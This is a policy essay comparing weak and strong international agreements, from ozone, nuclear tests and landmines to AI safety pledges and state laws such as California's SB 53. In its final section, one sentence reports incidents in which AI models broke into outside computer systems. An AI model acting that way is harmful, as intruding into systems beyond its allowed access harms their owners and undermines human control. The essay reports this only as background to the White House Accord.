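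The later part of the chain is more doubtful. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues in *Uncivil Society* (2009) that organised opposition was tiny almost everywhere except Poland, and that the regimes collapsed because the people running them had borrowed heavily from the West, could not compete with it and lost confidence. Mikhail Gorbachev's refusal to send troops in 1989 also mattered a great deal. A country evidently did not have to sign the Final Act for one-party rule to end. Albania had refused to sign, and its rulers gave up one-party rule in December 1990, about a year after most of their neighbours. Helsinki may still have had some influence there, because events in neighbouring countries may have brought Albania's rulers down.

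The same doubt applies to the stronger texts. The Copenhagen and Moscow commitments came after most of the communist governments had fallen, and the new governments were glad to make them. Only the Vienna agreement of January 1989 came earlier, and by then Gorbachev had been in power for nearly four years. The Final Act provided the meetings at which governments adopted all these commitments, but changes of leadership and regime explain much better than the Act does why governments were willing to adopt them.

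### Conditions the cases share

| | First text | First binding limits | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | March 1985 | September 1987 | 2½ years |
| European air pollution | November 1979 | July 1985 | 5 years 8 months |
| Helsinki | August 1975 | None in the same series; former communist states joined the European human rights convention from 1992 | About 17 years |

In each case some governments already wanted more than the first agreement gave them. The Scandinavians kept pressing for more on both kinds of pollution, the Americans on ozone, and the western Europeans on human rights. All three agreements also led to further meetings. No reluctant government controlled all the information about its own conduct, because scientists could measure pollution in the air and dissidents could smuggle out reports.

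Each time, something outside the agreement also changed. The ozone hole was discovered and new substitutes became available, German forests began dying, and Gorbachev came to power. Without these events, the first agreements might have stayed as they were for much longer. A weak agreement may therefore be most useful because it gives governments a forum and a draft to use if they suddenly become willing to act. Its value is hard to judge beforehand, since an agreement that will later be strengthened looks much like one that won't.

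The agreements strengthened at different speeds partly because the problems differed. Mitchell and colleagues note that agreement is easier when the countries causing a problem also suffer from it than when some are upstream and others downstream. Every country loses ozone, but much of Britain's sulphur fell on Norway and Sweden. In the Helsinki case, the governments violating human rights were not the victims, and they expected to lose power if they stopped.

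Only the ozone treaties combined trade penalties, payments to poorer countries and the power to tighten limits by majority vote. Their task was also the easiest in one respect, because fairly few companies made the chemicals and some of them expected to profit from the replacements. Only the air pollution agreements relied on a shared model of which countries' pollution was harming which others. Only Helsinki traded unrelated issues, with acceptance of existing borders exchanged for human rights commitments, a kind of bargain that Benvenisti and Downs think is harder to make in bodies with narrow mandates.

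## Weak agreements that stalled, were bypassed or were refused

Stronger commitments followed the first ozone, air pollution and Helsinki agreements. In four other cases, governments stalled after a weak agreement, bypassed it or refused it. In 1963 they accepted a partial ban on nuclear tests, but they took another 33 years to agree on a full one. In 1992 they accepted non-binding principles on forests, and they still have no forest treaty. In 1996 they agreed on weak rules for landmines, but by the end of the next year more than 120 of them had signed a complete ban that they had negotiated in separate talks. In 2025 many governments refused a weak treaty on plastics.

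### Nuclear tests

During the 1950s the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded most of their test bombs in the open air. An American test series in 1954 spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. By 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive metal that collects in bones, was appearing in American wheat and milk. The historian Paul Boyer reports in *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) that 77 percent of Americans in late 1959 wanted to continue the testing moratorium then in effect. The moratorium collapsed in 1961. According to Live Science's *How many nuclear bombs have been used?*, governments carried out 178 tests in 1962, more than in any other year.

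The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests. They could not agree on how to check for underground explosions, which can look like small earthquakes on a seismograph. Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and Moscow would allow no more than three. In August 1963 they set the problem aside and signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The treaty addressed the problem of fallout, according to the National Security Archive (2003), which publishes declassified documents.

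The table divides the 2,056 tests in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* at the end of 1963.

| | Tests to the end of 1963 | Tests since |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 |
| France | 9 | 201 |
| China | 0 | 45 |
| India, Pakistan and North Korea | 0 | 11 |
| Total | 600 | 1,456 |

The later period is much longer, so the totals exaggerate the change. The three countries that negotiated the treaty carried out about 470 tests from 1955 to 1962 and about the same number from 1964 to 1971. The treaty changed where they tested but not how much. This was partly because President Kennedy needed the military chiefs' support to get the treaty through the Senate, and promised them a vigorous programme of underground tests, which a stronger agreement would have banned.

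The treaty did reduce fallout, which was what most people had feared. According to the United Nations, an underground test releases very little radioactive material if the explosion stays contained. France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively, but on a smaller scale. Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* puts their combined atmospheric tests at about 32 megatons, compared with 247 megatons for the Soviet Union.

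Public pressure faded quickly. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the organisation disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The share of Americans who named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent by 1965.

The treaty was not the only possible cause. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noticed the change in January 1964 and attributed it to the treaty, the easing of the conflict over Cuba and signs of better relations with Moscow. The poll also asked about war in general, not about testing. The Vietnam War later took up much of the peace movement's energy, but the Student Peace Union collapsed a year before the United States sent large numbers of troops there. The treaty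 therefore probably contributed to the decline. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World*, which is otherwise favourable to the treaty, agrees that pressure to stop testing declined once fallout was no longer a major public concern.

In the carbon tax experiments, people supported the tax less partly because they overrated a mild alternative, but Americans in 1963 were correctly reassured that there would be less strontium in their milk. The treaty dealt with the part of the problem they could see, and few people campaigned against the part that remained. Telling the public how little the treaty did to slow the arms race might not have kept them interested.

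#### What the partial ban led to

Defenders of the 1963 test ban treaty point to what followed it. By 1975, 106 countries had signed it and 99 had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The nuclear powers had agreed to keep their weapons out of space and off the ocean floor, and the United States and the Soviet Union had limited their missile launchers and missile defences. Foreign Policy In Focus calls the test ban a turning point in world history. Boyer lists most of these agreements but adds that both countries kept developing and deploying nuclear weapons rapidly. It is also hard to know how many of the later agreements depended on the test ban, since the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments a strong reason to negotiate.

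Progress on limiting nuclear tests was slow. A 1974 agreement limited underground explosions to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but did not take effect until 1990. In 1991 the members of the 1963 treaty met to consider amending it into a full ban. But each of the three original parties could veto amendments, and the United States and Britain were opposed.

The best opportunity before that came under President Carter. Between 1977 and 1980 American, British and Soviet negotiators worked on a full ban, and the Soviet side accepted inspections in principle. The American weapons laboratories and military chiefs objected, and the talks lapsed after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. These years fall within Boyer's period of public apathy, so a movement as strong as the one of 1960 might have made a difference, though it probably could not have got a treaty through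 the Senate after the invasion. The partial ban may well have delayed the full one, but it probably doesn't account for most of the 33 years.

A full ban on nuclear testing had to wait until the Cold War ended. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and formal talks on a ban began in 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Conference could adopt a treaty only by consensus, and India blocked it. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September 1996. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, calls this an unusual ending.

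Supporters had escaped one veto, but the treaty gave each of 44 named countries another, because it takes effect only when all of them have ratified it. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44: the United States, whose Senate rejected it in 1999; Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023; and China, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Egypt and Iran.

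The full ban on nuclear testing is not in force, but countries have largely kept to it. Only North Korea has tested a nuclear weapon this century, most recently in 2017. The partial ban has been in force since 1963, yet countries have tested more than 1,400 weapons since then. Legal status is a poor guide to what either agreement achieved, although countries may have kept to the full ban mainly because their governments had already decided to stop testing.

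In *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, says that the treaty's monitoring network works better than its negotiators expected but could miss a very small explosion. He adds that on-site inspections are not available until the treaty takes effect. In 2026 the United States accused China of conducting such a small test in June 2020, but the seismic data were inconclusive. President Trump had already announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, but it had not done so by September 2026.

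### Forests

Before the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, the United States and other rich countries proposed a treaty to protect forests. Malaysia, India and other developing countries objected that rich countries had cleared much of their own forest and now wanted to restrict how others used theirs, while offering little money. Governments settled on a statement of principles that had "non-legally binding" in its title and affirmed each country's sovereign right to use its own forests.

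Two temporary UN bodies then discussed forests from 1995 to 2000 and produced about 270 proposals for action, but no agreement to start treaty talks. In 2000 governments replaced them with a permanent body, the UN Forum on Forests. Under its founding resolution, the Forum was to consider within five years whether to recommend a mandate for a legal framework. Governments could not agree, and in 2006 they put off the question of a treaty until 2015. In 2007 they adopted a non-binding instrument with four broad objectives, such as reversing the loss of forest cover. In 2015 they extended the arrangement to 2030, again without a treaty.

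Dimitrov counts the Forum among the institutions he calls empty and has argued that governments created it to forestall a treaty. The case for this is strongest after 2000. By then the United States had changed sides and, like Brazil, opposed a treaty, and both accepted a powerless Forum. Whenever the question of a treaty came up, governments could use the Forum to postpone it, and the annual meetings and review date made the postponement look like part of a process.

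But Canada and the European Union, which wanted a treaty, also accepted the Forum, because its five-year review kept their proposal alive. Governments had failed to agree on treaty talks in 1992, 1997 and early 2000, before the Forum existed. Any large forest country could stop a treaty by refusing to negotiate one, so opponents hardly needed a decoy. Dimitrov's claim holds only if the Forum defused a threat to override those opponents, and there is little sign of such a threat. The history fits better with his other explanation, that governments felt unable to walk away from failed talks with nothing.

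The Forum also did little to calm campaigners, because many of them had already given up on a treaty. By 1997 a large group of environmental organisations was publicly opposing one, using the entrenchment argument. They feared that governments would write rules to suit the timber trade and that a weak treaty would then crowd out better measures.

In 1993, the year after the Rio summit, campaigners, foresters and timber companies turned instead to buyers of wood and founded the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood from well-managed forests. The European Union later banned imports of illegally cut timber. In 2023 it also adopted a law against selling beef, soya, palm oil and other goods from recently cleared land, but then postponed applying it. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that deforestation has slowed from about 17 million hectares a year in the 1990s to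 about 11 million in the last decade. National policies, especially in Brazil, explain some of that decline, and nobody has shown that the UN Forum on Forests contributed much.

The forest case shows that a weak agreement can lead to very little for more than thirty years, but it is poor evidence that the agreement was the reason.

### Landmines

In May 1996 governments revised a UN protocol on landmines. The revision required mines to be detectable and restricted where armies could lay mines that did not disable themselves, but it let armies keep using mines and gave them up to nine years to comply with some of the rules. Every country in the talks had to agree, and the heaviest users of mines would not accept stricter rules, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026).

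That October, Canada invited 50 governments and 24 observers to Ottawa to discuss strategy. At the end of the meeting, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them to return in fourteen months to sign a finished ban. The governments that accepted the invitation negotiated the text outside the UN's disarmament bodies, working closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. At the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, they could adopt the treaty by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it did not get them. On 3 and 4 December, 122 countries signed the treaty, which took effect in March 1999.

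The supporters of a ban had not refused the weaker protocol, and many joined both agreements. The protocol also binds the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, none of which has joined the ban. It may have contributed to the ban, though by a different route from the one incrementalists describe. The talks brought campaigners and sympathetic governments together at a series of meetings, and they learned from the result how little they could get by consensus.

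By 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual survey. Global Rift reports that 32 members have cleared every known minefield on their territory, and the number of countries with contaminated land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Peace made clearance possible in some of these countries, so the treaty was not the only cause. But destroying a stockpile is clearly a concrete step by a government, and the 1996 protocol did not require it.

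#### The withdrawals

In the spring of 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced they would leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Poland was the last of the five to leave, in February 2026. All five border Russia or are close to it. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Ukraine is still a member but says it has suspended the treaty until the war ends, though the treaty does not allow this. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) called on other members to condemn the withdrawals loudly.

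The treaty's text has not changed since 1997, but its depth has increased for Finland and Poland. As long as they did not expect a land war, it required them to give up a weapon they had little use for. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it required them to give up one that their armed forces wanted. Both countries stayed in this strong agreement only until it became burdensome. Downs and colleagues would not find this surprising, since the treaty has no penalty for leaving beyond the disapproval of other members.

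Going ahead without the military powers contributed to this. It made a complete ban possible in 1997 but left members next to Russia exposed. If negotiators had waited for Russia, the treaty would probably have looked like the 1996 protocol, and Finland's mines would still be in storage. The five countries are still bound by that protocol, so the weak agreement is now their fallback after leaving the strong one.

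The treaty still has 162 members, and three countries joined during the latest survey's reporting period, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The increase is weak evidence of the withdrawals' effect, because about half of the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria.

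### Plastics

In March 2022 governments agreed to negotiate a binding treaty on plastic pollution, covering plastic from production to disposal, and gave themselves about two years. A session in Busan, South Korea, was supposed to finish the treaty in December 2024 but ended without agreement. Jendrischik (2026) explains in *Plastikabkommen* that the central dispute is over a cap on production. About 100 countries want the treaty to address the growth of production. Most plastic is made from oil and gas. According to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit, and the United States wants provisions on waste management and reuse instead.

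Delegates tried again in Geneva in August 2025. Near the end of the session the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, proposed a text with no limit on production and no binding controls on toxic chemicals. The European Union called it unacceptable. Colombia, Britain and many island states also rejected it, and Panama's negotiator said it amounted to surrender. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and their allies were also unhappy because the text did not clearly exclude production from the treaty's scope. The United States had urged other governments before and during the session not to accept production limits.

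A second draft, issued during the last night, also failed. It acknowledged that current production levels were unsustainable but still set no cap. On the final morning the European Union called the session's work a basis for further talks, while the small island states complained that they were again going home with too little progress. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait said the drafts had not reflected their views, and China described the outcome as a temporary setback.

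Many of the ambitious countries in Geneva rejected the weak text, and people often describe this as choosing no treaty over a weak one. But the oil producers did not accept the text either, so it might have failed even if the ambitious countries had accepted it. Countries lose less by refusing a weak deal if the other side would have blocked it anyway.

#### After the refusal

In February 2026, governments elected Julio Cordano of Chile to replace Vayas as chair of the talks. Jennifer D. (2026), in *Traité plastique*, reports that an informal meeting in Nairobi in mid-2026 was meant to revive the negotiations. Eco-Business' *As plastic talks move behind closed doors, observers worry* describes complaints from supporters of a strong agreement that the new process was excluding them. In August, campaigners said that a new paper meant to guide the negotiators had diluted key measures, according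 to SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026).

Cordano released a revised version in early December. Under it, the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives", and delegates could use other wording in it to exclude plastic production, or just levels of production, from the treaty. Cordano says that plastic products don't count as derivatives in this sense. It also has an option to phase out products with harmful chemicals, which the plastics industry opposes. An adviser at the Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, told the Associated Press that the revised version "reads like the U.S. and Saudi wish list". Formal talks resume in Nairobi in March 2027, and CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026) reports that Cordano thinks governments could reach a deal there.

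Nearly sixteen months of refusal have produced no treaty and no better text. On the main question, the paper now before the negotiators may be worse for the 100 countries than what they turned down, though it is only a list of options and they can still reject the ones they dislike. Björn Beeler, a campaigner at the International Pollutants Elimination Network, says the number of countries demanding action on production and toxic chemicals has been growing, which would mean that refusal has not weakened the coalition.

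Refusing a weak plastics treaty has done little harm so far. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer took three and a half years to enter into force, so a plastics treaty adopted in Geneva would probably not be in force yet. The harm will grow if the talks drag on, particularly for countries that need help to collect and dispose of waste, because even a weak treaty might have provided that help. Refusal is worth that harm only if signing a weak treaty would make a strong one less likely. Many of the governments that refused seem to believe it would, because they think the oil producers would have no reason to discuss production again once they had a treaty on waste.

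### Accepting, bypassing and refusing compared

| | Weak deal | What governments did | Public pressure afterwards | Another forum | Stronger agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Partial ban, 1963 | Accepted it | Fell sharply | Used in 1996, to get round one veto | 1996; not in force but largely observed |
| Forests | Principles, 1992 | Accepted them | Moved to companies and importers | Certification and trade rules, but no treaty | None |
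| Landmines | Revised protocol, 1996 | Accepted it, then bypassed it | Stayed high | Ottawa talks | 1997; without the largest military powers |
| Plastics | Draft texts, 2025 | Refused them | Still high among campaigners | Possible but unused | None by December 2026 |

Public pressure for a stronger agreement fell most after the agreement that did the most immediate good. The 1963 treaty removed the fallout that had frightened people, while farmers and children were still stepping on mines after the 1996 protocol, and campaigners could point to this. These cases are awkward for both sides of the debate. Dimitrov expects empty agreements to reassure the public, but here people were not easily satisfied by an agreement that changed nothing they could see. An agreement that fixes the visible part of a problem may be more likely to delay action on the rest, but it would be strange to refuse it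 for that reason. Negotiators could instead use the time when the public is still paying attention to write in a date for dealing with the rest. The 1963 treaty mentioned an end to all tests as an aim but set no date.

Governments could bypass the landmine talks because each gained from a ban even if others stayed out. A country that clears mines from its own land protects its own people. Countries that want to save the Amazon or the forests of Borneo, however, can't do it by signing a treaty with one another. They need the countries where the forests are to join, or a way to press them through trade.

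Plastics fall between the two. A hundred countries could ban certain products at home and cap their own production, but factories in the United States, China and the Gulf might make more. The 100 would probably need trade restrictions like those in the Montreal Protocol, and a large enough share of the world market for the restrictions to hurt countries outside the group. The European Union would bring a large market. The group's potential members are still negotiating by consensus with the oil producers, which suggests that they doubt the plan would work or don't want the trade dispute it would start.

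Governments have tried refusal by itself in only one case, the plastics talks, and it has brought nothing better so far, though sixteen months is a short trial. The countries that want to limit plastic production have refused a weak text but have not yet prepared a treaty of their own, so they have less to bargain with than Canada and its partners had in the 1997 landmine talks. The landmine ban is sometimes cited as a success for refusal because governments in Oslo would not weaken it to keep the United States. But they had already accepted the weaker protocol, and they had a majority ready to sign the ban without the United States.

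These four cases can't show how often each of the three choices works, because governments are more likely to bypass a weak deal when a strong one is within reach, and more likely to accept a weak deal when it isn't. Most of the countries that signed the landmine ban had little need for mines, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union thought in 1963 that they needed to keep testing nuclear weapons. If most of the countries in the mine talks had thought they needed mines, a weak protocol might have lasted for thirty years. If the two superpowers had seen little need for tests, they might have agreed to a full ban in fourteen months.

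## What has happened to AI agreements and pledges since 2023

Governments and companies began making formal promises about the dangers of advanced AI only in 2023, so the record is much shorter than the record on ozone or nuclear tests. Several places have already turned companies' promises to publish their safety plans into law, but companies have mostly weakened their promises to hold back a model they can't make safe. Governments have set up shared research but have not agreed to limit what anyone may build.

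| First step | What it asked | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledges to the White House, 2023 | Test models, share information about risks, guard against theft | Hardened into a federal order, which the next president revoked |
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Study the risks together and keep meeting | Research continued; later summits said less about danger |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Publish safety frameworks; hold back models with unmanageable risks | Publishing hardened into law; holding back weakened |
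| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Keep AI consistent with human rights | Too early to say |
| Paris and New Delhi summit statements, 2025 and 2026 | Support broad principles | Unchanged |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue, 2025 | Report on the science and hold meetings | Too early to say |
| US-China talks, 2026 | Hold a dialogue and tell each other about incidents | Too early to say |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Set internal controls and hire auditors | Too early to say, though it has gained deadlines |

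### Declarations between governments

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union issued a declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The signatories, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable ("frontier") AI models could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to study the risks together and to meet again. The declaration resembled the start of a framework convention, but it was not a treaty and did not commit anyone to negotiate one.

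Some of the work that began around Bletchley has lasted. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has led an international scientific report on AI safety, which was published in full in January 2025 and again in February 2026. Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute to test models, though in 2025 both governments dropped "safety" from the name. The scientific report is useful, but it summarises published research rather than measuring what each country or company is doing, as the European monitoring programme did for sulphur.

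The later summits drew more countries but focused less on AI's dangers. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security. In New Delhi a year later, more than 80 countries, this time including the United States and Britain, endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mostly about spreading AI's benefits.

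None of these statements required governments to do anything difficult, so the later ones could not demand much less than the first. The change of topic is more important, because the New Delhi text gives campaigners less to hold governments to than the Bletchley text did, even though far more countries accepted it.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The treaty takes effect after five signatories ratify it, including at least three of the organisation's own members. A year after it opened, no signatory had ratified it. The ozone convention also took years to enter into force, so one slow year is weak evidence against the treaty. Its terms are a better reason for doubt, because governments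 must apply its rules to public bodies but have wide discretion over private companies, which build nearly all the most capable models. Governments can also exempt national security.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue among governments. The dialogue's first two meetings are due in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue covers military AI, and the panel is not allowed to tell governments what to do. The United States voted against the list of panel members in February 2026. A similar panel preceded the climate negotiations by two years, but it had the support of the largest emitter.

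Talks between the United States and China could matter more than any of these, but the two governments have put very little from them in writing. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. When Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some joint guardrails but did not name any. China, in its account, called for keeping AI under human control. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

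Two years earlier, the White House had at least put in writing that Presidents Biden and Xi wanted humans to control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more decisions, but nobody can quote it to either government as Soviet dissidents quoted the Helsinki Final Act to theirs.

### From pledge to law

The Biden administration presented the 2023 company pledges as a step toward regulation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made them in July, and eight more companies joined in September. The pledges were not binding, and they applied only to future models more capable than those already available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. In the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), officials said that companies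 were taking immediate steps while the government moved urgently on regulation. The Center for AI Safety strongly supported the pledges in *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* and hoped they would lead to binding ones.

Some binding duties did follow quickly. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among much else, required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described the order as building on the pledges and announced that Apple had joined them. But President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* recounts. The reporting duties lasted less than fifteen months because a president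 can cancel an executive order with a signature.

The Seoul commitments had more lasting results. In May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough, as ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports. Each company would set its own thresholds for unacceptable risk. Four more companies joined later. METR, which evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies in 2025.

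Legislators then made this document, usually called a safety framework, a legal requirement. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act does the same. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice as a recognised way to comply, and its first step is to write a framework. The table shows the main terms for large developers.

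| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Framework | Write it, follow it and give it to the regulator | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
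| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

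The two American laws in the table apply in full only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The European maximum is much higher, at $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion. Downs and colleagues would probably expect the American laws to work only as long as they require little more than companies already do.

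#### Whether the pledges shaped the laws

The best evidence that voluntary pledges led to stronger rules is in the text of California's SB 53. In the law's findings, legislators wrote that major developers already published safety frameworks as an industry practice, but that some companies' reporting was still not consistent or complete enough. They therefore made publication compulsory. This is a fairly clear case of a voluntary commitment becoming binding law, and it happened within seventeen months of the Seoul summit. Companies that had kept their pledges could also comply at lower cost because they already had the staff and documents, and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

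The case that pledges led to laws is weaker for Europe. The European Parliament voted for rules on the large models behind chatbots in June 2023, a month before any company made a pledge to the White House. Public alarm after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 could explain both the pledges and the laws. The companies' frameworks probably influenced the content of the European code more than Europe's decision to regulate.

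California also shows what might have happened without the weaker law. In August 2024 its legislature passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required them to hire outside auditors. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used for risky purposes. He did not argue that voluntary pledges had made the bill unnecessary, so his veto is not good evidence that the pledges blocked a stronger law. The same senator's SB 53 followed a year later, without the ban or the audit requirement.

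SB 53 then shaped New York's law, which ended up weaker than the bill the state's legislature had passed but stricter than SB 53 on incident reporting. The bill, passed in June 2025, banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The final version dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90% and adopted much of California's wording, which Hochul presented as a way to give the two states a common standard. New York kept a much shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents.

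So a weak law in one state gave the governor of another a ready-made alternative to a strong bill. Without it, she might have signed the strong bill or vetoed it, as Newsom had vetoed his. Illinois supports the more hopeful view that weak laws lead to stronger ones, because its legislators kept the basic model and restored audits. The three laws look like slow progress from publication toward outside checking, though none so far has brought back the rule that would have stopped a release.

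### The promises companies revised

Companies have broken or delayed many of the simpler promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) graded 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was a little over 50 percent overall and 17 percent on protecting models from theft. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, particularly on security, where there are good reasons to keep details private. But one purpose of the pledges was to let outsiders see what companies were doing.

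The Seoul signatories had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft, promised a revised version within three months, missed that deadline and published one in August. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a report on the model's safety. That summer, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of violating the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. This is roughly what people who think weak agreements build norms would predict, since Google defended its conduct instead of rejecting the promise.

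The promise to hold back dangerous models has fared worse. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would announce any such change and still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a narrower policy that depends partly on whether it is ahead of its competitors. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that the company would not help anyone by stopping training while others carried on.

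Both companies gave the same reason, and it is a reasonable one. A company that stops alone loses customers and influence, and a less careful rival may build the dangerous model anyway. A company is therefore most likely to break a promise to hold back when it makes that promise alone. The Seoul commitments did nothing to fix this, because they had no penalties and let each company choose its own thresholds. The burden of publishing a document is about the same whatever rivals do, which may be why the publishing half of the commitments survived and became law.

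The laws might encourage companies to promise less. Under SB 53, a developer can face a fine for breaking its own framework, but it may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore does little to stop companies from weakening their frameworks, and a company that expects to struggle with a strict promise has a legal reason to remove it first, much as Japan's television makers had a reason to hold back. There is no good evidence that SB 53 caused any particular revision, since OpenAI's change came months before the law and Anthropic attributed its own to competition.

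Like the laws, Anthropic's revised policy increased disclosure but weakened the commitment to stop. It now requires regular public reports on risk and, in some cases, outside reviews of those reports.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, three years after the first pledges, six companies made new ones at the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made the 2023 pledges, were not among them. The new document is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models broke into outside computer systems.

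The one-page Accord calls for internal controls, outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board committee. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the controls should monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

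The people involved immediately disagreed about whether the agreement was a first step or the whole answer. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told reporters it was a start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, contrasts Amodei's reaction with that of David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who treated the job as done. The text mentions future laws or regulations only vaguely. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

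A critic could cite that remark as evidence, because it presents a weak agreement as an alternative to a strong one. But Trump already opposed federal legislation, and Duball describes Congress as deadlocked, so it is hard to argue that the Accord displaced a law that would otherwise have passed. It could displace one later, if Congress becomes more willing to act and the companies can cite their auditors as a reason not to legislate.

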